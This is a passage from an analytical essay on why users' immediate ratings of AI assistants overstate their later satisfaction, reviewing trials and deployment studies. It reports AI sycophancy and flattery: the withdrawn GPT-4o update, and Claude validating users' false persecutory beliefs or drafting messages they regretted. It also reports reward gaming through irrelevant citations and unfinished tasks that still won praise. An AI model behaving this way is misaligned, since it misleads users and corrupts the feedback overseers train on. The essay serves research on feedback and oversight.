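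The average rating across all 323 participants rose slightly, from 5.68 to 5.94. The AI coach's users began much higher than the control group, at 6.83 versus 4.73, but after two weeks this lead had shrunk from 0.86 to 0.32 standard deviations. For the second round, Schimpf and colleagues report only an overall average and comparisons between groups. These imply averages of about 6.3 for the AI group and 5.5 for the control group.

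The AI coach's rating fell by about half a point on a ten-point scale, while the rating of the control group's plain form rose. If whatever raised the control group's ratings also affected the AI group, the coach's rating ended about 1.3 points lower than it would otherwise have been. This decline happened without a reveal, and it fits the idea that an engaging conversation impresses people more on the day than it does later.

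This trial doesn't establish that participants mispredicted their feelings, though, because, as in the "rate later, no reveal" group of the four-group design, they could learn facts unaided. In two weeks, they found out whether their goals were realistic. Average progress was modest even in the AI group, at 3.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, and hardly better than in the questionnaire group (3.34). They also found out that Leon did little to keep them on track. In comments after two weeks, 24% of the AI group complained of too little support, such as reminders or check-ins. The AI group's sense of being accountable for its goals also fell by 0.63 points on a seven-point scale. A user who expected the coach to follow up was mistaken about the product, and an accurate description could have corrected that mistake.

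### Feeling better without knowing why

A fading benefit can easily be mistaken for a forecasting error. A trial for people who had been through a breakup shows the difference clearly. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested *overit*, a chatbot based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one conversation of about 20 minutes, it asked users what they had concluded about themselves from the breakup, then challenged those beliefs and helped them consider other explanations. A control group only filled in surveys.

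After a week, distress scores on a 16-item questionnaire had fallen by 9.23 points in the chatbot group and 3.68 in the control group. After about five weeks, the reductions were 9.84 and 7.26. The chatbot group's advantage had shrunk by more than half, but its members hadn't relapsed. Among people who answered both follow-ups, chatbot users improved by a further 1.46 points between the first and second, while the control group improved by 2.58.

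No single user could have noticed that the advantage was shrinking, because she knew she felt better than she had five weeks earlier but not how she would have felt without the chatbot. If she credited it with her whole recovery, her later rating would be too high, because people who had never used it recovered nearly three quarters as much. Gilbert and colleagues' research suggests that people don't foresee how well they will recover from a breakup. A user who doesn't expect to recover unaided may credit whatever help she received. Waiting longer to ask for a rating would then make it a less accurate measure of the chatbot's effect.

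Menzel and colleagues asked participants twice whether they would recommend the app. On the first day, the chatbot averaged 7.92 out of 10 and the survey-only version 5.80. A week later, the chatbot was still well ahead, but the published results are percentages (55.7% and 22.8%) rather than averages, so the change in ratings can't be calculated from the published figures. Participants also never predicted how distressed they would be, so the trial contains no forecast to compare with their later feelings.

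### Advice and companionship without a lasting gain

Larger trials have found that people like AI conversations and act on them without becoming happier. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, as did 62% of those with the most serious problems.

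In a study by Luettgau and colleagues, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse right after the conversation than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the two groups' well-being did not differ. Participants were then also asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?", and the problem group answered no more favorably than the hobby group.

Bad advice is not an obvious explanation, because licensed professionals helped the researchers build a filter that caught harmful messages before anyone saw them, and it had to catch very few. But the trial did not test whether the advice was right for each person, and its ratings can't show whether participants mispredicted their feelings. On the first day, participants rated, among other things, how concrete and useful the advice was and whether they intended to follow it. At the follow-up, they answered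 a different question, and they never said how much better they expected to feel. Someone who asks how to negotiate a raise may be fully satisfied with the answer without expecting it to improve his general well-being. Levine's group warned against comparing general well-being scores with feelings about a particular event.

Studies of repeated use give better evidence that first impressions don't last. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk briefly with an AI every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions friendlier and more personal, which they call relationship-seeking, and others colder and more formal. After each conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the AI was, from 0 to 100.

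On the first day, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used to train AI overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behavior. The size of the overestimate depends on whether the friendly versions are considered alone or compared with the cold ones. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 per session, or nearly 4 points. More than half of the change in the difference therefore came from rising ratings of the cold versions.

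Both changes matter for training because preference models learn from differences between answers. A developer who used only first-day ratings would reward friendliness nearly three times as strongly as one who used last-day ratings. But the friendly versions were still rated higher after a month, so using later ratings would have weakened the incentive for friendliness without reversing it. The friendly and cold versions scored about the same on helpfulness, and this hardly changed over the month.

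Each of these ratings was about a new conversation, so the decline is not a rating gap as defined here. A person may enjoy the first conversation, remember it fondly and still be bored by the twentieth. Participants also didn't predict how much they would enjoy later sessions, so the decline doesn't show that they mispredicted their feelings. They may have expected the novelty to wear off. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had a similar reason to separate getting used to an AI from other causes. In the five-day trial of relationship advice reported in *Tailored to you*, repeated exposure had a larger effect than personalization on how useful people found the AI and how close they felt to it.

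The friendly versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health compared with the cold ones, but they made people sadder when the conversations ended and more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more over the month while liking it less. A company that used return visits as a substitute for later ratings would conclude that these people were growing more enthusiastic when they were enjoying the AI less.

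Preferences can change with use. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues asked 981 people whether they would choose AI for discussing personal issues. The share who said yes rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those who had talked to ChatGPT about personal topics every day, but stayed at about a fifth among those who had kept to impersonal topics. If use changes what people want, a later rating may be higher because the user has come to like AI more, even if the original help was no better than it seemed. The test for changed tastes described earlier would help detect this.

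### Misjudging the time and effort saved

Users can make factual errors about themselves as well as about an AI's answer. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (May 2026) reported that people overestimate how much AI helps them with simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming five Olympic medalists. Some participants predicted how long such tasks would take and how much mental effort they would need, rating the effort on a seven-point scale. Others did the tasks, either alone or with a chatbot.

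| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Effort alone | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |

People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5. On the easier tasks, AI made them 10 seconds slower, largely because writing a prompt took so long. People correctly predicted how long they would take alone but underestimated how long they would take with AI. They also expected AI to reduce effort by 0.90 points, but it reduced it by 0.62. Here they were right about the effort of using AI and overestimated how hard the task would be without it.

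A clock can correct the error about time, so that error counts as a missing fact in a broad sense. It doesn't involve unverifiable correctness, because the user can check the chatbot's sum, which may be right. The error about effort is closer to affective misprediction, because people can discover that they overestimated how tiring a task would feel only by doing it. Different people made the predictions and did the tasks, so the study measures average errors rather than any individual's.

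Either error could raise an immediate rating if a user credits the assistant with saving a minute it didn't save. The rating may not fall later, because someone who always uses AI for a task never finds out how quickly he would have finished it alone. Yu and colleagues' third experiment suggests that practice with AI makes this worse. People who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone, and they were more inclined to believe it was faster. A developer who waited a month and asked again might get the same inflated rating, unless the app also showed users how long they had taken.

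## Ratings and regret in conversations with deployed assistants

Someone who never finds out that an answer was false has no reason to change his rating, and neither does someone who never times himself working without AI. Trials follow volunteers for a few weeks at most, but companies that run assistants keep records of ordinary conversations, and some users return to say what happened after they took the advice.

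Sharma and colleagues published a study of such records in January 2026. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To study approval, they used 563,612 other conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025, that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down.

### Beliefs, value judgments and actions

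The study looks for the three kinds of harm described earlier, which affect a user's beliefs, value judgments and actions. Anthropic's summary illustrates all three with a user who asks whether their partner is being manipulative. If Claude agrees without question, the user may come to believe something false. If it tells the user to put self-protection ahead of communication, it may displace a value the user really holds. If it drafts a confrontational message and the user sends it unchanged, the user has done something they might not have done alone and may regret.

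A transcript rarely reveals what a user truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. They compare this to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about the illness, but this does no harm if the doctor acts in what the patient considers their own best interest. They call harm "actualized" when the transcript contains signs that it has happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

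A small language model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as coding help, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the potential for harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, Opus's grades matched a person's 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. The first three rows of the table come from the December conversations and the last two from the rated ones.

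| | False beliefs | Value judgments | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate potential | 1 in 245 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 113 |
| Severe potential | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Signs of actualized harm | 1 in 2,100 | None found | 1 in 5,600 |
| Approval where potential was moderate or severe | Above average | Above average | Above average |
| Approval where harm was actualized | Above average | Below average | Below average |

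Users gave a thumbs up in 79.8% of all rated conversations, and in a higher share of those with moderate or severe potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subject areas, which makes it less likely that coding conversations explain the difference. Those conversations seldom carry this potential, and they could lower the overall average if users complain whenever the code fails.

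Timing may explain part of the difference. The share of thumbs up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, while conversations with potential for harm also became more common, so more of these conversations come from months when ratings were higher overall. Timing could add about 4 points at most, because no month's average was higher than 83.7%. The ratings also can't show whether users would have liked a more careful answer less, since they didn't see one.

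### False beliefs that users kept and messages they regretted

The most useful comparison for explaining the rating gap is between users who adopted false beliefs and users who regretted what they had done.

Users who had visibly adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs up than average. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of about 50 conversations in which people came to believe, for example, that intelligence agencies were watching them or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. Some of these people ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result, and some lost money or got into legal trouble. Most still expressed belief rather than regret.

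Approval was far below average among users who had acted on Claude's words and regretted it. Another group of about 50 conversations involved people who had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, often to love interests, relatives or former partners. Some recipients blocked or rejected them. The senders said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Approval was also low for regretted value judgments, but that result probably rests on very few conversations. Sharma and colleagues found no such cases in the December sample, and no clear examples to test their classifier on.

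A factual error presumably doesn't affect ratings until the user discovers it. The shopper discovers hers when she turns on the television. Participants in Gebreegziabher and colleagues' two-week study changed their minds after running code an assistant had written, or after reading a work message that made them reconsider earlier advice. One had followed an AI's cooking instructions, found parts of them confusing, turned to YouTube and ended up with less food than expected. Someone who believes that his neighbors are spying on him has no similar moment of discovery. In many of the conversations about persecution, users treated every new event as further proof.

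If this reading is right, neither time nor a bad outcome is enough to lower a rating. A man who cuts off his brother because of an imagined plot suffers a real loss, but he may blame the plot and remain grateful to the assistant that helped him see it. His later rating would then be as high as his first, as with the invalid will.

### How far the comparison supports this reading

Some of the contrast comes from how the conversations were sorted. An action counted as actualized harm only if it came with regret, resentment or a recognition that it didn't reflect the user's own judgment. People who regret following an assistant's advice tend to rate it badly, which is how Sharma and colleagues explain the low approval. People who sent a message written by Claude and were happy with the result were left out of this group.

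Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people send messages that an assistant wrote. Of these, 900 are pleased, and 90% of them give a thumbs up. The other 100 regret it, and 40% of them give a thumbs up. Approval among all 1,000 is 85%, which is above Claude's average, but a study that counts only those with regrets would report 40%.

The rules also made high approval among the believers more likely. Both regret and strong conviction were possible signs of a false belief, and the examples given to the classifier include a user who thanks the AI for opening their eyes. Someone who writes that is also likely to click the thumbs up. A fairer comparison would include everyone who believed a false claim and everyone who sent a drafted message, whatever they said about it afterwards.

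Given these problems, the difference between the two groups is weak evidence about whether facts or feelings cause more of the rating gap. The believers' ratings are still informative on their own. These users had accepted something false, and some had already suffered for it, but their approval hadn't fallen below average. One would expect this if people rate an answer by whether they think it is true. Similarly, students in Jones and colleagues' study rated two AIs as about equally reliable, though one was always right and the other always wrong.

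None of these users, however, rated the same help twice. A thumbs up or down belongs to one response, but the analysis treats it as a rating of the whole conversation up to that point. If a woman tells Claude that its message ended her engagement, and Claude replies with a thoughtful apology, her thumbs up might be for the apology. The believers may have clicked within minutes of being convinced, so many of their ratings were probably immediate. The study therefore supports the claim that undiscovered errors do not show up in ratings, but only up to the moment of rating. Some believers may have changed their minds a month later and never returned to say so.

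The false beliefs in the study also differ from the shopper's. The classifier had to judge whether a claim was false using its best estimate of expert opinion, rather than researching every claim. It could recognize a well-known conspiracy theory, but it would probably have missed a false statement about a television's resolution, or the outdated workplace policy that the realtor passed on. The rules also excluded wrong calculations and faulty code. The 79.8% average must therefore include ratings of many answers with ordinary errors, some of which the users never noticed.

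Invented facts were rare even in the conversations with potential for false beliefs. Most often, Claude had enthusiastically agreed with something the user already suspected, and the most common subject was what another person thought or felt. Few users can check such a claim, so it resembles a credence good. But many of these users were also asking for agreement. A woman who asks whether her ex still loves her, and is told that he certainly does, may reject a correction even from the ex himself, in which case the correction would not lower her rating. Her approval may come as much from wanting agreement as from being unable to check the answer.

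People who click a thumbs up or down are not typical users either. Anthropic notes that they probably rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad. Feedback is also scarce. In *Feedback by Design*, a separate project, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4% of which contained written feedback. They also interviewed 16 regular users of AI and identified four obstacles to good feedback, including difficulty verifying answers. If people hold back feedback when they can't tell whether an answer is right, the answers that are hardest to check will also get the fewest ratings.

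### What people regret about a message

The remarks of people who regretted their messages point to several different causes, though the published summaries give these remarks as illustrations rather than exact quotations. These people seem at first to be the best evidence of mispredicted feelings in deployed assistants because they could read every word before sending it, just as the man with the breakup message could, and because the classifier's rules excluded regret about technical problems and factual errors.

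The remark "I regretted it instantly" is the closest example of a mispredicted feeling. Someone who regrets a message as soon as they send it hasn't had a reply yet, so a bad reply can't be the reason. They may have expected to feel relief and felt dread instead.

"It wasn't me" is a complaint about authenticity. The sender may have known exactly how the message would make her feel and still dislike having spoken to her sister in words that weren't her own. She could object to that even if her sister replied warmly. Sharma and colleagues would count this as harm because the action didn't express the user's values, whether or not she had mispredicted her own feelings.

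A person who wishes he had listened to his own intuition may have predicted his feelings correctly. He had doubts but set them aside because the assistant sounded sure. His mistake was trusting the assistant's judgment more than his own, perhaps because he overestimated its reliability.

Bad outcomes probably account for much of the regret. If a man sends a sensible apology and his former girlfriend blocks him because she has just met someone else, he may blame the message when he was just unlucky. This would be an example of the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found.

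Some of these regrets may involve false information. In many conversations about romance, Claude wrote the message, said when to send it, and estimated how likely it was to work. If a user sends a message because Claude overstated the chance of success, that mistake belongs under unverifiable correctness, although the classifier might record it as a regretted action.

The transcripts don't record users' predictions before they sent a message, so a researcher can't use them to separate these causes. They also miss users who regretted a message but didn't tell Claude in the same conversation, so Sharma and colleagues treat their rates of actualized harm as lower bounds.

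### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

High approval of harmful conversations matters more if it affects training. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model trained to score helpful, honest and harmless answers highly. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a harmful kind of response and generated 32 answers to each. Selecting the answers that the model scored highest didn't make harmful ones much more or less common. The model's scores therefore didn't show the strong preference for harmful answers that users' raw ratings suggest, but they did little to discourage such answers.

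OpenAI had used such ratings more directly. On April 24, 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers on things such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback can favor agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse. But the update also changed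 how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs data.

OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI chose to act on the users' approval over the testers' unease and later called this the wrong decision.

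OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This account is compatible with either explanation of the rating gap, and with others.

Three hypothetical users might have given the update a thumbs up. The first suspected a colleague of sabotage, and the model wrongly agreed. He was mistaken about a fact. The second was furious with her boss, and the model encouraged her to resign that night. She might have known everything relevant about her job but misjudged how she would feel afterwards. The third showed the model a mediocre poem and enjoyed the praise without quite believing it. He made neither kind of mistake, although he might have tired of the praise over time, as Kirk and colleagues'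 participants became less enthusiastic about friendly AI over a month.

OpenAI published no figures on how common each case was. It did not report asking users to rate the same answers again, or checking whether the answers they had liked were accurate. It withdrew the update within days, probably before most people could see how its advice had turned out. Users could see the flattery in the answers, so much of the dissatisfaction may have had little to do with hidden errors or feelings that took time to change. The episode is good evidence that a company can release a worse model because users approve of it in tests, but poor evidence about why they approved.

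### Surveys of people who say AI advice harmed them

Surveys can reach people who never return to a conversation to complain. PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (2026) cites a 2025 Pearl.com survey of 2,000 American adults, in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. Pearl.com is a platform for professional services, so it has a commercial interest in people doubting free AI advice.

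Even an impartial survey couldn't separate bad advice from luck in how things turned out. If a chatbot told someone to put all his savings into one company's shares and the price happened to rise, he would have nothing to report.

Such surveys also miss any harm that people haven't noticed or don't blame on the AI, just as the ratings do. If a chatbot wrongly told a self-employed woman that she couldn't deduct the cost of her home office, she could overpay her taxes by hundreds of dollars every year and still tell a pollster that the advice had cost her nothing.

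This makes comparisons between kinds of advice misleading. Suppose investment advice harms 10% of the people who follow it, and nine in ten of those harmed notice. Advice about wills harms 30%, but only one in ten of those harmed notices. In a survey, 9% would report harm from investment advice and 3% from advice about wills. The advice about wills would look safer, although it harms people three times as often.

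## Why each cause needs its own remedy

A lawyer who read AI-drafted wills would find errors that a survey of users misses, because a lawyer can recognize an invalid clause even if no one has complained about it. But the lawyer couldn't predict whether a wedding speech that delights its author today will seem pompous to him next week. Missing facts and mispredicted feelings need different remedies, and a company that picks the wrong one can spend a lot of money and still have misleading ratings.

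### Telling raters the answer

The most direct remedy for missing facts is to tell raters whether an answer is correct before they rate it. People learn from this quickly. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, which gave students feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded 56% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, its success rate did not change systematically.

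The students learned less about why the AI was wrong. They rated accidental errors and deliberate misleading about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the researchers had instructed the AI to mislead them. A rater who knows an answer is false may still be unable to tell a developer what to fix.

The bigger difficulty is that somebody has to know the correct answer. Jones and colleagues point out that in everyday life the truth may emerge late, as with career advice, or be hard to separate from other causes, as when an employer rejects an application. On historical or personal matters it may never emerge. Even when the developer knows the answer, the rater still decides how much an error matters. For example, a rater might take half a star off a surname story for a wrong date, but should give the lowest rating to an answer that gets a dose of medicine wrong.

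When nobody can check a particular answer, a developer can at least tell raters how often the assistant is right about such questions. In the surname example, users who learned that only 60% of the stories were true would lower their average rating from 4.30 to 3.70 without checking any of them. In Dandekar and colleagues' study, a short video of a car's past behavior was enough to shift drivers' choices, which suggests that this kind of information can change what people approve of. But true stories would lose as many points as false ones, so a preference model still wouldn't learn which stories to favor.

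### Experts and their limits

Ordinary raters can miss things that experts notice, even when looking for them. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to distressed Reddit posts, sometimes as a close friend and sometimes as a therapist. They then looked for endorsement, where a reply agrees with the writer's account of who or what was to blame. Of 30 instances that two clinically trained raters both marked, a majority vote of ordinary raters caught only 18. Ordinary raters also found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4), although the friend endorsed the writer's view more and did less to suggest other perspectives. A developer training on those helpfulness ratings would have no reason to discourage endorsement.

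However, the two experts agreed only moderately about endorsement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.40, compared with 0.80 on whether a reply was soothing. Endorsement also isn't always a mistake, because the writer's boyfriend may be as selfish as she says.

Experts are more consistent about plainer faults. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) examines conversations in which experts judged the replies dismissive. In 48% of these conversations, at least one crowd rater thought the reply validated the person's emotions or showed understanding, while no two experts ever disagreed in this way. The 48% figure overstates how often the crowd as a whole was wrong, because one dissenting rater was enough for a conversation to count.

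The expertise also has to match the question closely. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed cases where an AI judge had disagreed with them, and saw its reasons. Experts whose field was only close to the topic switched to the AI's answer significantly more often than those who knew the topic deeply. The latter generally treated the difference as a matter of opinion. If a developer asks a family doctor to rate answers about a rare heart condition, the ratings may therefore partly reflect the AI's opinion.

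### Checking aids that persuade without informing

Since experts are expensive, developers also try to help ordinary raters check answers themselves. The simplest aid is a list of sources, but it can raise ratings even if nobody reads the sources. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzes people's choices between pairs of answers from AI systems that search the web. In a statistical model of those choices, irrelevant citations raised an answer's appeal almost as much as citations that supported a claim (0.27 versus 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. An assistant trained on such choices could improve its scores by adding irrelevant references.

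Researchers are less easily impressed by the number of citations. *SciArena* (2025) reports that users of a similar platform for scientific questions preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of that platform's comparisons, made by people who could open the cited papers. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that drew on more varied sources was 1.8 points more likely. These effects are small, and the two platforms differ in both users and questions, so comparing them can't show whether training, access to the papers or habit makes researchers less swayed by citation counts.

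Another aid is an AI critique, in which a second model points out possible errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI found that their critic caught more bugs in computer code than paid human reviewers. It also reported some bugs that didn't exist, though people working with the critic reported fewer of these than it did alone. A rater who can't check the original answer may not be able to check the critique either.

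Debate tries to solve this problem by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers. A person reads or questions them and decides which is right. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had participants judge claims about COVID-19 and compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the truth half the time.

| | Correct before | Correct after |
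|---|---|---|
| Debate between two AIs | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One AI adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The single adviser, which resembles an ordinary assistant, was a poor aid. When it argued against judges who had been right, about half of them gave up the correct answer. Among people who began with mainstream views and were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0 points with the single adviser and by 9.9 after a debate.

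Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a larger gain on obscure scientific and technological subjects. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and did not improve with a single adviser. But each judge chose between only two statements, so random guessing would have scored 50%. A weighted vote of several judges raised accuracy to 65.3%. When AI models replaced the human judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

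Debate therefore helps, but it leaves many errors uncorrected. It is also slow. Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes each, and few users would spend that long deciding whether to click a thumbs up.

### Scoring the result instead of asking anyone

For some tasks, a developer can check the result without a rater, for example by running a program's tests or looking up a booking in the airline's database. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) compared such checkable results with users' reactions as a source of training. Two small language models worked on simulated tasks by day and were trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted.

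In one set of tasks, the models acted as customer service agents for simulated customers who couldn't see the company's records. A separate model judged each attempt by how the customer reacted. It read the reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted had failed. One customer asked for all their upcoming flights to be cancelled and thanked the agent warmly, although the agent had not finished the task. The larger model's success rate on test tasks fell from 23% to 4% in a month. Kongsilp concludes that a user's verdict is worth learning from only when the user could check the result.

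Training on true results worked better, but the gains were narrow. In a simulated shop, a model trained this way raised its score from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and kept it there. Nearly all of the gain came from learning to finish a purchase, which it did in 19% of the test tasks before training and 99% afterwards. The products it bought matched the shoppers' requests no better than before. In customer service, the larger model trained on true results improved slightly with airline customers but fell from 32% to 10% on telephone problems, which it had not been trained on. The models were tiny, the users were simulated, and the customer service tests had only three runs per condition, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger assistants. The narrowness probably will, because training on a score can reward only what the score measures, and no database records qualities such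 as whether an apology was kind.

### Asking people who have lived with the result

None of these remedies helps a user who knew the facts but misjudged his own feelings. The obvious remedy is to ask him again later. Luettgau and colleagues managed this over a short period, with about 95% of their participants returning after two to three weeks. Their results also show why a later rating needs a comparison group. People who had followed the AI's advice about a personal problem rated its value about one point higher out of five than people who had ignored it. But the difference between those who followed advice and those who ignored it was the same among people who had only talked about hobbies, so a high rating may reflect the satisfaction of having done something, or the kind of person who follows advice.

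A series of short reports can show when a feeling changes. Kirk and colleagues asked people about their mood immediately before and after every conversation for a month. On average, the friendlier versions of the AI improved mood by 2.5 points more than the colder ones, but their benefit shrank by 0.12 points with each session. Neither a single rating on the first day nor a single questionnaire at the end would have shown that an early lift had declined.

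Repeated reports are most useful when they cover the user's life as well as the AI. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to an AI that flattered them, challenged them or did neither, or to no AI at all. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks. They rated the AI's helpfulness and reported how much time they spent with other people and how satisfying they found it. Someone might enjoy every conversation with the flattering AI and find friends more tiresome without connecting the two. Researchers can detect this effect only by comparing users of the flattering AI with participants who were not flattered.

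Users can also learn from others who have taken the same advice. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Women who saw only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting the man made errors about half as large as those who saw his photograph and profile. That experiment had just 25 participants, but a second one, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them, found a difference in the same direction. In both, people wrongly believed that information about the event itself would make their predictions more accurate.

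An assistant could use such reports before a user commits to a plan. Someone who loves the idea of writing a novel at five every morning might reconsider on hearing that, of 400 people who tried it, 60 were still doing it a month later. Averaging many reports also evens out individual luck. But the reports help only if the other people resemble the user, and they can't reveal an error that none of those people noticed. For example, people who are happy with a will and don't know it is invalid would still recommend it.

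### What happens when the remedy meets the wrong cause

In the surname example, using only one remedy, either waiting or revealing the truth, would have left more than half of the 1.30-point gap.

In training, the mistake can do more harm than inflating an average. Suppose a true surname story eventually earns 4.0, and a false one earns 1.5 from users who discover it is false and 4.0 from those who never do. An honest "no reliable record survives" earns 2.5. If a quarter of the users with false stories find out, those stories average 3.4 in the later ratings, and training favors inventing a story over admitting ignorance. It favors the honest answer only if more than 60% find out. Waiting another year won't change this unless it leads more of them to check the parish records. For the same reason, the people in Sharma and colleagues' study who believed that spies were watching them are unlikely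 to correct their ratings unaided.

A fact check is just as useless for the wedding speech. The bride's name is right and the story about the canoe is true, so the user keeps his five-star rating until he comes back to the speech after a break. A note saying that everything in it is accurate might even make him more confident.

Simulated hindsight seems to avoid both the wait and the need for someone to discover the error. It works when the simulator has the facts. In Liang and colleagues' shopping task, each product had a price and eight listed features, so the simulation only had to show whether the television had 8K. Giving raters part of this information narrowed the gap between satisfaction and true utility, and giving them all of it aligned the two.

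No such list exists for the man's feelings a month after his breakup message. A language model would have to predict them from what people have written about breakups, and much of that describes fear beforehand or misery in the first week. In Gilbert and colleagues' 1998 study, students who imagined a breakup expected to be much less happy than students who had been through one were. A simulator trained on predictions like the first group's could repeat their mistake and present it to the rater as hindsight.

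Keeping the conversation out of the simulator is also a weaker safeguard when the simulator has to predict feelings. It works for a television, whose resolution doesn't depend on anything the chatbot said. But the man's feelings may well depend on the wording of the draft, or on what the assistant told him about his reasons for leaving. A simulator that ignores those words leaves out part of the cause, but if it takes them into account, training can reward whatever words make it predict contentment.

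A developer could improve the simulator by fitting it to reports from people who had lived through a breakup. This would automate asking others who took the same advice, and the simulator's predictions would be only as good as those reports.

### One mortgage, two diagnoses

A hypothetical case shows why the choice of remedy matters. A woman inherits $60,000, almost exactly what she owes on her house. An assistant advises her to pay off the mortgage and says her lender charges no fee for early repayment. She gives the answer five stars and takes the advice, but three months later she lowers her rating to two stars.

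Suppose first that the lender does charge 2%, or $1,200. She knew how she felt about debt and fees, but the assistant misinformed her about the fee. Showing her the clause in her contract before she rated the answer would have lowered her rating. Waiting to ask for her rating would also work if the final statement lists the charge on its own line, but not if the lender folds it into the balance and she never notices. Reports from other customers would help only if some of them had noticed the charge.

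Suppose instead that there is no charge, and that the assistant also told her she would have only $2,000 left in savings. She pictured the relief of owning her home outright, but it lasted two weeks, and since then she has worried every time the boiler makes a noise. Checking the contract would have confirmed the whole answer. She would have learned more from people with similar savings who had done the same thing, and the developer would learn more by asking her again after those three months.

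The developer sees five stars followed by two in both cases, and a wrong diagnosis would teach the assistant the wrong lesson. If the customer lowered her rating because of the hidden charge, the assistant should learn to ask for the contract or admit that it doesn't know the terms. Training on the later rating alone might teach it that people dislike paying off their mortgages, and it would then discourage the next customer, whose lender charges nothing and who would have been delighted. If the first customer mispredicted her feelings, fact-checking would leave the advice accurate but still unsatisfying. The assistant should instead learn from later ratings that people in her position are often happier keeping several months' expenses in the bank.

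Showing a random half of such users the relevant clause before they rate would tell the cases apart, because ratings would drop right away only if the clause revealed a hidden charge. If she loses her job in the second month, her two stars may reflect neither cause, because keeping the money would look wiser only in hindsight.

### Matching the remedy to the help

A developer can't run this test on every question, but can often guess from the type of help which remedy to try first. The table sorts help by when users can tell whether it was correct and by whether people can predict how they will feel about it.

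| When correctness shows | Feelings easy to predict | Feelings hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
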